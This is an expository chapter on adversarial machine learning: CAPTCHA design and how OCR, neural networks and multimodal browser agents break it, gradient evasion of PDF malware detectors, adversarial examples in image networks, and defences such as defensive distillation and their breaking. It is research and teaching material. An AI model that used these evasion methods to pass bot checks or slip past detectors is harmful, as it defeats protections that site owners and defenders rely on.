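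Robust optimisation doesn't require knowing the attacker's costs, but it does require a list of the changes he can make, and its guarantee covers only those changes. The deletion-proof filter protected against missing words but not against good-word attacks, which add words. The prediction game allowed both. On the provider's mail, the senders in the logistic regression version added about 22 words to the average spam message and removed about 31, but hardly changed legitimate mail.

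Developers later applied robust optimisation to neural networks through adversarial training, in which they train a network on inputs altered to raise its loss as much as possible. The limit on these alterations usually applies to each input separately, as in El Ghaoui's boxes, rather than to the training set as a whole. The simple formula for the worst-case margin holds only for linear classifiers, so developers of neural networks have to search for the worst change and may not find it.

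## CAPTCHAs and the machines that solve them

A spam filter's owner runs a classifier, and the spammer alters messages to mislead it. A CAPTCHA reverses the roles. The website's owner produces the misleading inputs, typically a word in bent letters with lines drawn across it, and admits any visitor who can read them, while the attacker runs a model to read them. The noise is much the same as in image spam, but here it is meant to keep out spammers, who want free accounts for sending mail.

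### A test resting on an unsolved problem

Andrei Broder and colleagues built the first such test in 1997 to stop programs from submitting web addresses to the search engine AltaVista. At Yahoo, bots (automated programs) signed up for thousands of free email accounts every minute and sent junk mail from them. Online polls were also vulnerable. In a 1999 poll on the website Slashdot about the best graduate school in computer science, students' bots cast most of the votes. MIT finished with 21,156, Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000.

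A group at Carnegie Mellon designed a test for Yahoo and coined the name CAPTCHA, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) presents the idea as a form of cryptography. Cryptographers can rarely prove that nobody will break a code, so they show that breaking it would require solving a problem nobody has managed to solve, such as factoring very large numbers. Von Ahn and colleagues replaced factoring with an artificial intelligence problem. In their definition, at least a share α of people must pass the test with probability above β, and any program that passes with probability above η must be convertible into a solution to a problem that AI researchers agree is hard.

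They called this a win-win situation. Either no program passes, and websites can tell people from machines, or somebody writes a program that passes and so solves a useful problem. The argument fails if the program can take a shortcut, so they required the test's code to be public, with only the random numbers behind each puzzle kept secret. A test that mixed paragraphs from a secret book with computer-generated ones and asked which made sense would not qualify, because an attacker who got hold of the book could pass without any advance in AI.

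Von Ahn and colleagues conceded that many AI researchers expected all such problems to be solved eventually. But a CAPTCHA only has to resist programs for the few moments a visitor has to answer it, whereas an encrypted message may have to stay secret for years. A site can also repeat the test to widen a small gap between people and machines. Suppose people pass 90% of the time and the best program passes 10% of the time. If the site sets six puzzles and requires at least five correct answers, it admits about 89% of people and about one in 18,000 attempts by the program. Repeating the test takes users six times as long, and it doesn't help once programs do as well as people.

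### Finding the letters

Yahoo's test, EZ-Gimpy, showed one distorted word from a dictionary of 561. A harder version, Gimpy, showed about seven overlapping words and asked for three of them. Mori and Malik broke both in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (2003), using a general method for finding known shapes in cluttered images. Their program sampled points on the edges in the image, recorded how the other edge points lay around each one, and compared these patterns with those of stored letters. It then joined the likely letters into strings and picked the best match among those that were dictionary words. The program read 158 of 191 EZ-Gimpy images correctly, or 83%, and a version that looked for whole words reached 92%. In Gimpy, the overlaps made single letters unrecognisable, but the whole-word version found three correct words 33% of the time.

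Manuel Blum, one of the test's designers, was delighted, particularly because the technique was so general. *Up to the Challenge*, a news article about the attack, also quotes Yahoo's Udi Manber as saying "with my Yahoo hat on, there's more work to be done". The following year, *Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs*, by Moy and colleagues, reported a 99% success rate on EZ-Gimpy. The win-win argument held only partly, because the small dictionary of 561 words made the reading problem much easier. A program that guesses at random from the dictionary is right about once in 561 attempts, and a bot can make thousands of attempts.

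In *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (2004), Chellapilla and Simard of Microsoft attacked six CAPTCHAs then in use without relying on a dictionary. They split the task into segmentation (finding each letter) and recognition (identifying it). For segmentation, they wrote a short custom program for each CAPTCHA. One program, for instance, thinned the picture until stray lines vanished, then thickened what was left. For recognition, they trained a neural network on labelled examples.

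| Test | All letters located | Each located letter recognised | Whole puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 47.8% |
| Yahoo, second version | 58.4% | 95.2% | 45.7% |
| Yahoo, EZ-Gimpy | 56.2% | 90.3% | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 4.9% |
| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 4.9% |

The last column is the product of the other two, with the recognition rate raised to the power of the number of letters. Google's puzzles averaged 6.5 letters, which gives 0.102 × 0.893^6.5, or 4.9%. With the letters already located, the same network would have solved about 48% of Google's puzzles. Google's letters stood close together and often touched, so the simple segmentation program usually failed to separate them.

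Segmentation is harder because a program must also reject everything that isn't a letter. Non-letters are too varied to sample properly in training, so a network often confidently labels a stray arc as a letter. If it finds 20 candidates for 8 letters, there are 125,970 ways to choose the 8.

In *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition*, Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) tested 44 employees of a software company and a neural network trained on 90,000 examples on distorted characters that were already separated. When the characters' outlines were mildly rippled, people and the network did equally well. At a setting three times as strong, people did badly while the network still got more than 99.5% right, and at four times it got over 96%. The network had trained on exactly this font and these distortions, but any attacker can get the same advantage by collecting samples.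 Rippling each letter more therefore made the test harder mainly for people.

Microsoft instead added arcs that looked like pieces of letters, and used a test of this kind for Hotmail registrations. Chellapilla and Simard expected it to be much stronger, but it was also broken. *Video CAPTCHAs*, which later proposed a different test, cites break rates as high as 60% for Hotmail.

Another service, reCAPTCHA, took its pictures from scanned books. It showed two words, one with a known answer and one that character-recognition software had failed to read. A user who typed the known word correctly had probably read the other one correctly too, and the service compared several users' answers to digitise the book. Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009. In 2013 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google trained a neural network to read house numbers in Street View photographs, and it also read reCAPTCHA's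 hardest distorted text with 99.8% accuracy. The network identified the whole string of characters directly from the picture, without a separate program to locate them, so crowding the letters no longer gave much protection.

### What an answer is worth

Few attackers need anything like 99.8%. If one automatic attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, each solved puzzle costs c/p on average. The alternative is to pay a person a price h for the answer, so the automatic attack pays when

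p > c/h.

Chellapilla and Simard wanted people to pass more than 80% of the time and programs less than 0.01%. They derived the limit for programs from the cost of an automatic attempt relative to a human answer. Around 2010, services that paid people to type answers charged roughly $1 per 1,000. If an automatic attempt costs a ten-thousandth as much as one of these answers, an attack that succeeds 4.9% of the time needs about 20 attempts per solved puzzle and is still about 490 times cheaper.

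The site's owner can also raise c, the cost of each attempt. If the owner blocks any network address that fails repeatedly, the attacker must keep renting new ones. At a hundredth of a cent per attempt, the attack with a 4.9% success rate costs 0.2 cents per correct answer, twice the price of using human solvers.

But h also limits what any puzzle can achieve, since even one that no machine can solve adds only a tenth of a cent to the price of an account. In *Explaining CAPTCHA* (2026), Rijo calls the test's premise "economic rather than cryptographic". On this view, a CAPTCHA makes it more expensive to do things in bulk, and von Ahn and colleagues' definition does not cover an attacker who hires people. Some attackers reportedly avoided paying wages by relaying puzzles to visitors of pornographic sites, who had to solve them to see the content, though the wiki Devopedia notes an argument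 that this was not really economical.

For email, Chellapilla and colleagues recommended requiring more than one puzzle per account. If a spammer pays for one answer at sign-up and sends 1,000 messages before the provider closes the account, the answer adds a ten-thousandth of a cent to the cost of each message. Requiring a puzzle every 100 messages makes that added cost ten times as high. The provider can also use its spam filter to decide which accounts must solve more puzzles.

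### From answers to behaviour

During the 2010s most sites replaced letters with grids of photographs, in which visitors had to pick out the traffic lights or buses. Programs came to solve these too. Rambler's *Устарела ли CAPTCHA в эпоху ИИ?*, a Russian summary of Sun's *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?* (2026), reports that researchers solved 70% of reCAPTCHA's picture puzzles with inexpensive deep learning in 2016, and that a model solved all of them in 2024. Researchers have also proposed using adversarial examples as puzzles, because they mislead neural networks but hardly affect people.

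In 2014, Google had already begun to judge visitors by signals such as how they moved the mouse and what they had done on the site beforehand. The second version of reCAPTCHA asked many visitors only to tick a box, and showed the picture grid to those whose signals looked suspicious. The third version sets no puzzle. Lenta.ru's *Почему CAPTCHA больше не защита* explains that it returns a risk score to the website in the background, and that the site decides whether to admit the visitor, check further or block them. Rival services such as Cloudflare Turnstile also weigh the visitor's cookies, browser and network address.

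Behavioural scoring puts the website and the attacker back in the roles of spam filter and spammer. The website runs a classifier, and the attacker changes his input until it looks normal, as Wagner and Soto did when they padded an intrusion with harmless system calls. In 2026 researchers tested a tool that imitates human habits to pass reCAPTCHA's second version. When the imitation failed, the tool quickly solved the picture puzzles. Sites also watch network addresses, and an address that solves many puzzles is soon given harder ones or blocked. The researchers whose model solved every picture puzzle in 2024 avoided this by using a new address for every attempt.

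### Multimodal models and browser agents

In 2004, a solver needed a new segmentation program and a new set of labelled letters for each test. Multimodal models, which take in pictures as well as text, can read a puzzle's instructions and attempt it without special training. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven of them on 18 real types of puzzle. The models reliably solved puzzles that mainly require recognition, at about the cost and speed of a person. They had much more trouble with puzzles that require precise positioning or several steps of spatial reasoning.

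Browser agents look at a page and then click, type and drag, so they must carry out a solution as well as find it. *CaptchaMind* (2026) reports that the strongest agents score about 40% on Open CaptchaWorld, a 2025 benchmark, far below people. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight agents on ten types of puzzle. Five of the eight read distorted text correctly at least 97% of the time, so the oldest form of CAPTCHA offers almost no protection against them. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% of the puzzles across all types, but 62% on harder versions of five types.

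Song and colleagues also checked how each agent reached its answer, for instance whether it had dragged a slider continuously or clicked near the middle of each target. On the eight CAPTCHA types where they could do this, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 24%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 71% to 45%. Their rules were simpler than a commercial service's, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. The drop still suggests why operators look at the process, since a model trained on pictures and text has learned much more about answers than about moving a mouse.

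Training on the process helps. *CaptchaArena*, by Zhang, Fan and colleagues (September 2026), compared agents with people on 4,000 puzzles of 20 types, which the team built itself. The agents' scores are for a single attempt, and the human score comes from only two people.

| Solver | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| People | 94.1% |
| Small model after training on these puzzle types | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, best of three commercial models | 69.2% |
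| GPT-5.4 | 49.4% |
| The same small model before training | 11.4% |

Much of the small model's early failure came from not submitting answers, rather than from trouble seeing the puzzles. It submitted an answer in only about a fifth of them, but averaged 56.6% on the four types that submit automatically. Low scores on some other benchmarks also come partly from a common browser-control framework that cannot make the fine movements certain puzzles need. After training, the model still added up dice correctly only 7% of the time, against 83% for people, and completed 44% of slider puzzles, against 99.5%. A version trained only on worked examples solved 70.5% of all puzzles with one try each and 86% with five.

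Stronger models do not always do better. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) points to a transcript that Anthropic published of a Claude model so capable that the company restricts access to it. The model had to find the shape that didn't match the others. It kept going over the same images, and the puzzle expired before it chose one. A single transcript is little evidence of how often the model fails.

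By the 1-in-10,000 standard, even a 24% success rate is a complete break. But that standard assumed that attempts cost almost nothing, and an attempt by a large model costs far more than one by a small recogniser. If a model costs about as much per puzzle as a person, an attacker who could already hire people gains little. The protection from high costs weakens as models get cheaper, and Zhang and colleagues' agent, with only 9 billion parameters, is small enough to run without a commercial provider.

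Website owners now also have to deal with agents they may want to admit, such as one booking a trip for a customer. Lenta.ru cites the security company Imperva's estimate that automated programs, including search engines and monitoring services, produced over 53% of the web traffic it observed in 2025. Browserbase, which runs browsers for AI agents, argues that any task with a correct answer will eventually be automated, and that sites should ask whether a visitor is trustworthy instead of whether it is human. The company has a commercial interest in sites admitting its customers' agents. @IT's *AIエージェント時代、CAPTCHAは消えるのか？* (2026) reports that Browserbase and Cloudflare are promoting Web Bot Auth, a system in which an agent presents a cryptographically signed identity that the site can verify. The signature proves only who operates the agent, so each site must still decide whom to trust, and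 an attacker's bot can pose as a person.

### The people who fail

Each time designers made the puzzles harder for machines, some people could no longer solve them. *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, by Microsoft researchers, described this problem in 2005. With its target pass rate of 80%, up to one in five attempts by genuine users would fail. Even the two people in Zhang and colleagues' test, who knew what to expect, failed 34.5% of the puzzles that asked them to pick matching pictures from a grid. In the 2005 letter study, people needed 19 seconds to type ten separate characters. At that speed, an eight-letter puzzle would take about 15 seconds, and six in a row would take a minute and a half.

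These averages leave out the people for whom a test is impossible. Von Ahn and colleagues noted that success could depend on a person's native language or senses, and that colour-blind people could have trouble with tests that use colour. Blind people cannot read a distorted word, and screen readers, which read pages aloud, cannot help because a bot could read any text that a screen reader could. The usual alternative is an audio test, with spoken letters or words behind noise. It cannot be used by people who are both deaf and blind, and its designers face the same trade-off because speech recognition has also improved. Rambler's summary mentions complaints that CAPTCHAs discriminate against disabled people, especially those with poor sight.

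With background scoring, most visitors never see a puzzle, but a person it wrongly rejects may have nothing to solve and no way to find out why. The cause can be as minor as a computer clock set to the wrong time. Lenta.ru reported that in 2025 many people in Russia could not open foreign websites protected by Cloudflare, because Russian network operators had restricted access to the service that ran the check.

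## Gradient attacks and the discovery of adversarial examples

Most evasion attacks known by 2012 targeted linear classifiers, in which every feature has a fixed weight, so an attacker can start by changing the features with the largest weights. A nonlinear classifier has no fixed ranking of features, because the effect of changing one feature depends on the rest of the input. In the early 2010s, a growing number of researchers thought this would make nonlinear classifiers much harder to evade.

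### A detector that seemed immune

The strongest evidence for this hope came from Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*. A PDF consists of objects arranged roughly as a tree, and each feature of their detector recorded whether a document contained a particular path through that tree. They found more than 9 million paths and kept the 6,087 that occurred in at least 1,000 files. On real files, their support vector machine missed 44 of 38,207 malicious documents and wrongly flagged 10 of about 90,000 harmless ones.

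The classifier used a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. Such a classifier doesn't weight features. It compares a new file x with a set of stored training examples and scores it by resemblance:

g(x) = b + the sum over stored examples i of αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

Here yᵢ is +1 for a malicious example and −1 for a legitimate one, αᵢ is the example's importance, γ sets how quickly similarity decreases with distance, and b is a constant. A file that scores above 0 counts as malicious.

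Šrndić and Laskov then attacked their own detector. They assumed that the attacker knew the whole model, since he could train a similar one or extract it from software on users' computers. He could add content to a file but not remove any, because removal might disable the attack. Against a linear support vector machine, he only had to add the features with the most negative weights. For the RBF version, they took the harmless file that the model classified with the highest confidence and copied all its features into each of 5,000 malicious files. The number of malicious files the detector missed rose from 28 to 30. They reported the increase as 0.025%, although 2 in 5,000 is 0.04%.

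The same trick reduced the linear classifier's accuracy to about 50%. Half the test files were harmless, so this could mean that nearly every malicious file got through. Šrndić and Laskov had no mathematical explanation for the difference. They suspected that the nonlinear transformation hid the features that mattered, and suggested that more interpretable classifiers are easier to evade.

Their ten-week trial on newly submitted files was less reassuring. In one week, the detector missed 1,842 malicious files that all had the same structure. It caught another 2,595 files, apparently from the same source, that differed only in having 11 additional paths. The missed files fell just on the benign side of the decision boundary, so even for this classifier a few features could decide the classification.

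### Following the gradient

Copying one harmless file into every malicious one is a fixed guess that ignores how the classifier scores the result. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, calculated the changes instead. Šrndić and Laskov were among the co-authors. Starting from a malicious file x⁰, the attacker solves this problem:

choose x to minimise g(x), while the distance between x and x⁰ is at most d_max.

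They looked for the lowest possible score because a defender could catch a file that barely passes by moving the threshold slightly. For an RBF classifier, the gradient of the score is

−2γ × the sum over stored examples i of αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ).

Anyone who has the model can compute the gradient of its score, so the attacker doesn't need to invert the model's nonlinear transformation. A small step against the gradient moves the file away from nearby malicious examples and towards nearby legitimate ones. The attack program takes such a step, pulls the file back if it has moved beyond the permitted distance from the original, and repeats until the score stops falling.

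Suppose a detector counts two keywords, /JavaScript and /Comment. It stores one malicious example with counts (2, 0) and one legitimate example with counts (0, 4). Let γ be 0.1, b be 0 and both αᵢ be 1. The attacker's file is identical to the malicious example, so it scores 1 − 0.14 = 0.86. The gradient at that point is about +0.05 for /JavaScript and −0.11 for /Comment. The attacker needs the script, but he can lower the score by adding comments.

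| Comments added | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 3 | −0.20 |
| 4 | −0.47 |
| 12 | −0.001 |

Three comments are enough. With 12, the file resembles neither example and its score is almost 0. The gradient is nearly 0 there too, so an attack that reaches such a region has no direction to follow. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term, the mimicry component, to the quantity the attacker minimises. It rewards resemblance to known legitimate files. This often requires more changes, but it leads the search away from regions where the classifier has seen no examples and its score means little.

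### PDF files and handwritten digits

For their PDF experiment, Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, with the counts of about 100 keywords as features. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords to a file. Adding keywords is easy because the PDF format allows a new version of a document to be appended to the old one. The researchers set each classifier to flag 0.5% of harmless files.

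Adding five to ten keywords got almost any malicious file past a linear support vector machine. In most cases, the attack kept raising the count of one keyword, /Linearized, because the gradient of a linear classifier is the same everywhere. RBF classifiers withstood more added keywords but also failed. Neural networks with one hidden layer at first seemed much more robust, because their scores were so flat far from the boundary that the search stopped after a few steps for most files. With the mimicry term, the attack evaded them too. A search that gets stuck can therefore make a classifier look more secure than it is, a problem that later recurred with defences for larger networks.

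The researchers also tested an attacker who did not have the model but knew its features and the type of classifier. He collected 100 files, used the target model to label them, and trained a surrogate on the results. He then prepared his attack on the surrogate. This attack succeeded only slightly less often than one with full knowledge of the target, although the surrogate had a fifth as much training data. The test favoured the attacker in one respect, because his files came from the same collection as the target's training data.

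The digit experiment used 28 × 28 pixel pictures and a linear classifier trained on 100 pictures to separate 3s from 7s. The attack could change a picture by up to 5,000 grey levels in total, the same as turning about 20 pixels from black to white. Without the mimicry term, the altered 3 looked only faintly like a 7, yet the classifier labelled it a 7. With the term, the final picture looked like a mixture of the two digits.

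According to Biggio and Roli, Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack themselves to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable. The 28-to-30 result had therefore reflected the weakness of one attack. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) points out that a larger malicious file takes longer to transmit and so infects fewer machines, but this hardly matters to an attacker who needs only a few keywords.

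### The smallest change that fools an image network

In December 2013, another group released a paper on the same kind of failure in much larger networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, studied several networks, including AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. They looked for the smallest change r that makes a network give picture x a chosen wrong label l:

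minimise ‖r‖₂, so that the network labels x + r as l and every pixel stays between 0 and 1.

Lowd and Meek had posed much the same problem for spam filters in 2005, except that they counted changed words where Szegedy and colleagues measured Euclidean length. For a deep network, an exact solution is out of reach. The researchers instead minimised a sum of two terms:

c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The first term penalises large changes, and the second is the network's loss when l is treated as the correct label. They searched over values of c for a small change that still produced the wrong label. To solve each problem, they used box-constrained L-BFGS, which estimates a function's curvature from successive gradients to choose better steps than plain gradient descent. The box constraint keeps every pixel within its permitted range.

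"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) calls a picture altered slightly to make a network mislabel it an "adversarial example". Its method found one close to every picture tested, on every network. AlexNet labelled a series of altered photographs as ostriches. Over 64 pictures, the average change was 0.0065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than 2 of the 255 brightness levels.

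These calculated changes caused more errors than much larger random noise. On handwritten digits, one network with two hidden layers misclassified every image after calculated changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel. Random noise about 16 times as large left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% right. Random testing would almost never have revealed the weakness.

Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. The limits for the eight layers with weights ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. That product is only an upper limit for the whole network, and a tiny change may never grow that much, because the same change need not reach every layer's limit. A small product, however, would have guaranteed that no tiny change could have a large effect.

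### Transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues expected each network to make its own errors. To test this, they split 60,000 training digits into two halves. They trained networks A and B on the first half, with layers of different sizes, and network C on the second half, with the same design as A. They then generated adversarial examples on A and tested them on all three networks.

| Network | Errors on unaltered digits | Smallest change that fools A | Same change enlarged to 0.1 per pixel | Random noise of 0.1 per pixel |
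|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | 100% | 100% | 2.6% |
| B, other design, same data | 2.1% | 26.2% | 98% | 2.8% |
| C, same design, other data | 2.1% | 5.9% | 43% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes transferred only modestly, especially to the network trained on different images. Slightly larger changes in the same direction transferred far better, while noise of the same size had almost no effect. Transfer also depended on which network was the source and which was the target, and enlarged examples made on C fooled A only 27% of the time. An attacker's surrogate therefore doesn't need to share the target's design or training data, provided the attacker can make changes somewhat larger than the minimum.

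### Who found what first

Biggio and colleagues and Szegedy and colleagues independently used gradients to find inputs that a trained classifier gets wrong. Biggio's group published first, at a conference in September 2013, and Szegedy's group presented its paper at a conference in 2014. Spam researchers had already been studying evasion since 2004. The idea of using a classifier's gradient to see how its inputs affect its output was older too, and *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* credits it to Golland's earlier work on "discriminative directions".

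Biggio and colleagues were the first to use gradients to evade nonlinear classifiers, including small neural networks, and the first to do so by computing the gradients on a substitute model of the same type as the target. Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small to see can make deep networks misclassify images, and that the same altered image can fool networks with different designs or training data.

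Biggio and Roli also claim the first adversarial examples on handwritten digits against nonlinear classifiers, and in an October 2025 talk Biggio described the digit classifier as an RBF classifier. But the 2013 paper and its 2014 follow-up both specify a linear classifier for that experiment. The 2013 paper's evidence that the attack works against nonlinear classifiers comes from its experiments on PDF files.

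Biggio and colleagues wanted to know how well a malware detector would withstand an opponent, so they limited the size of the changes and searched for the error the detector would make most confidently. The changes did not have to be invisible, because people don't look at a PDF's keyword counts. Szegedy and colleagues, by contrast, were trying to understand what image networks learn. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected that changing a network's answer would require visible alterations to the background or the object itself, but when they searched for the smallest change that would work, people could hardly see it.

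### Many small changes in the same direction

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples were rare points scattered densely among ordinary ones, as the rational numbers are among the real numbers. They would almost never turn up in a test set, although there would be one near every picture. This guess did not explain why the same examples fooled different networks.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued for a simpler cause, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. Against a linear classifier, an attacker who may change each of n inputs by at most ε does the most damage by changing every input by the full ε in the direction set by the sign of its weight. If the weights have average size m, this shifts the score by ε × m × n.

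A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, because each pixel has three colour values. Suppose that every weight has size 0.01 and every input changes by 0.007. The aligned changes shift the score by

0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 10.5.

If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel. The typical shift then grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so it is

0.007 × 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 0.03.

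The aligned change is about 388 times as effective, though both changes alter every input by the same amount. If the score is a log-odds, a shift of 10.5 can turn odds of 148 to 1 against a label into odds of about 245 to 1 in its favour. The same calculation for an image of a digit with 784 inputs gives an aligned shift of just 0.055, which helps explain why attacks on small images need larger changes per pixel.

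Deep networks are not linear overall. But many of their components are linear over wide ranges, because designers choose components that are easy to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the network as linear around the current picture and altered it in one step, by a change η:

η = ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the input)

The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient only once per image, while the earlier solver computed it many times. In the method's best-known example, changing each input value by 0.007 made the image network GoogLeNet label a panda as a gibbon. That change was the size of the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, after conversion to the network's own scale.

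When each pixel in images of handwritten digits was changed by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a shallow linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images. A maxout network, a deep network built from linear pieces, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its errors. Because the method needed little computation, it also made training networks on adversarial examples practical.

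Adversarial attacks also worked with physical objects. In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed altered images, photographed the prints with a phone, and found that a network still misclassified many of them. The same year, Sharif and colleagues misled face-recognition systems with printed eyeglass frames.

### Testing the linear account

Goodfellow and colleagues gradually enlarged the change to one image of a digit and found that the network's scores moved in nearly straight lines. The wrong labels stayed the same over a wide range of sizes. If adversarial examples were rare points, the label would have switched between right and wrong as the change grew. The result fits the linear account and helps explain why attacks transfer between models, because an attack only needs roughly the right direction and enough size.

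Goodfellow and colleagues also predicted that networks trained on the same task would resemble the same linear classifier, and so make the same mistakes. They tested adversarial examples made for a maxout network on two other models, a linear-type classifier and an RBF network. When both the maxout network and the other model were wrong, the linear-type classifier chose the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. They acknowledged that linearity did not explain all the shared errors.

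The radial basis function (RBF) network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested misclassified 55.4% of altered digits, but its average confidence in these mistakes was 1.2%, against 60.6% on ordinary digits. In a security system, low confidence is useful only if the system can withhold a decision or refer the case to a person. When the researchers tried to build deeper models that resisted attack in this way, the models could not fit their training data well.

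The same paper tested whether a model trained to capture what real pictures look like would resist attacks. A generative network of this kind misclassified only 0.88% of ordinary digits but 97.5% of adversarial ones. The paper also tested whether the quirks of individual networks would cancel out in a group. Twelve networks voting together had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole group, and 87.9% when it targeted only one member.

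### The shape of the boundary and fragile features

The linear account is incomplete because enlarging a picture adds terms to the classifier's score for the unaltered picture as well as giving the attacker more inputs to change. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argued that these two effects grow together, and found that enlarging digit pictures did not make a linear classifier noticeably easier to fool. They attributed adversarial examples to a boundary that lies close to the real pictures because it is tilted in directions in which those pictures hardly vary. The training data do little to prevent such a tilt.

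Another geometrical argument, which doesn't depend on the tilt, is that in a space with very many dimensions, even a small region of errors can lie close to most points. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) tested this on an artificial task, in which a network had to tell points on one sphere from points on a larger one in 500 dimensions. Networks that made almost no mistakes on random points still had a misclassified point near most correctly classified ones, so a tiny error rate does not rule out adversarial examples. The experiment is weaker evidence about photographs, which do not fill their space as evenly as points on a sphere.

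Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks rely on patterns that help predict the label but are too faint for people to notice, and that attackers change these patterns. To test this, they altered photographs so that a network gave each one a chosen wrong label, then trained a new network only on these photographs with their wrong labels. To a person, a typical training example was a picture of a dog labelled "cat". On ordinary photographs with correct labels, the new network got between 44% and 63% right, depending on how they chose the false labels, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes. The invisible changes must therefore have contained information about real cats. Different networks can learn the same faint patterns from similar data, which would explain transfer.

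Nakkiran's reply the same year, *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, narrowed the conclusion. He constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer between networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. Adversarial examples can therefore exploit either real patterns in the data or quirks of one trained model.

The explanations overlap. A fragile pattern can supply the direction in which many small changes add up, and a tilted boundary can make a network depend on that pattern. In 2025, Gorton and Lewis proposed superposition as another cause in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, and noted that researchers still had no agreed explanation. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has units, so the features overlap and a change aimed at one disturbs others. In small artificial networks, reducing the overlap made the network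 more robust, and training it to be robust reduced the overlap. They showed only the second effect in a full-size image network, which leaves open whether overlap causes the vulnerability there.

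## Defences for neural networks and how they were broken

From 2015, researchers proposed dozens of defences against adversarial examples. Most changed how a network was trained or processed images before they reached the network. Many did well in their designers' tests but failed within a year or two against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the specific defence they target.

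### Defensive distillation

The best known of the early defences came from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. It changes the last step of a network, the softmax, which turns a list of scores (one for each class, called logits) into probabilities. Dividing every logit by a number T, the temperature, makes the probabilities less extreme:

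probability of class i = e^(zᵢ/T) / the sum over all classes j of e^(zⱼ/T)

With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the temperature and the gap between the two logits. A gap of 5 gives the leading class a probability of 99.3% at a temperature of 1 and 51.2% at a temperature of 100.

Papernot and colleagues trained a network at a high temperature and recorded the probabilities it gave for each training picture, such as 80% for a seven and 20% for a one. They then trained a second network of the same size at the same temperature, using these probabilities instead of the plain labels, and set the temperature back to 1 when they used it. They expected the second network to be smoother than an ordinary one, so that small changes to a picture would change its answer less. The gradients that attackers follow shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰. The success rate of an existing attack fell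 from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes.

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner at Berkeley found that the gradients were small because the logits had grown, which had little to do with smoothness. Training divides the logits by the temperature, so a network trained at a temperature of 100 learns logits about 100 times larger to compensate. In their tests, the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. When the temperature is set back to 1, a gap between two logits that would have been 5 is about 500. The probability p changes with the gap at the rate p(1 − p), which is 0.0066 for a gap of 5 and about 10⁻²¹⁷ for a gap of 500. Networks usually compute in 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent anything so small, so the gradient is rounded to 0 and the attack has no direction to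 follow. But multiplying every logit by 100 does not move the point where the label changes, because the gap there is 0.

In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner modified a standard attack in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, shrinking the logits again before the softmax and making two other small changes. On images of digits, the modified attack produced the chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reported experiments that got past distillation with just a variant of the fast gradient sign method.

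### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Repairing one attack for one defence does not help with the next defence. In August 2016, Carlini and Wagner published *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which gave a more general attack for each of the three usual measures of distance. To make a network give picture x the wrong label t, the attacker looks for a change δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖ + c × f(x + δ), while every pixel stays between 0 and 1,

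where

f(x′) = max(the largest logit of any class other than t − the logit of t, −κ).

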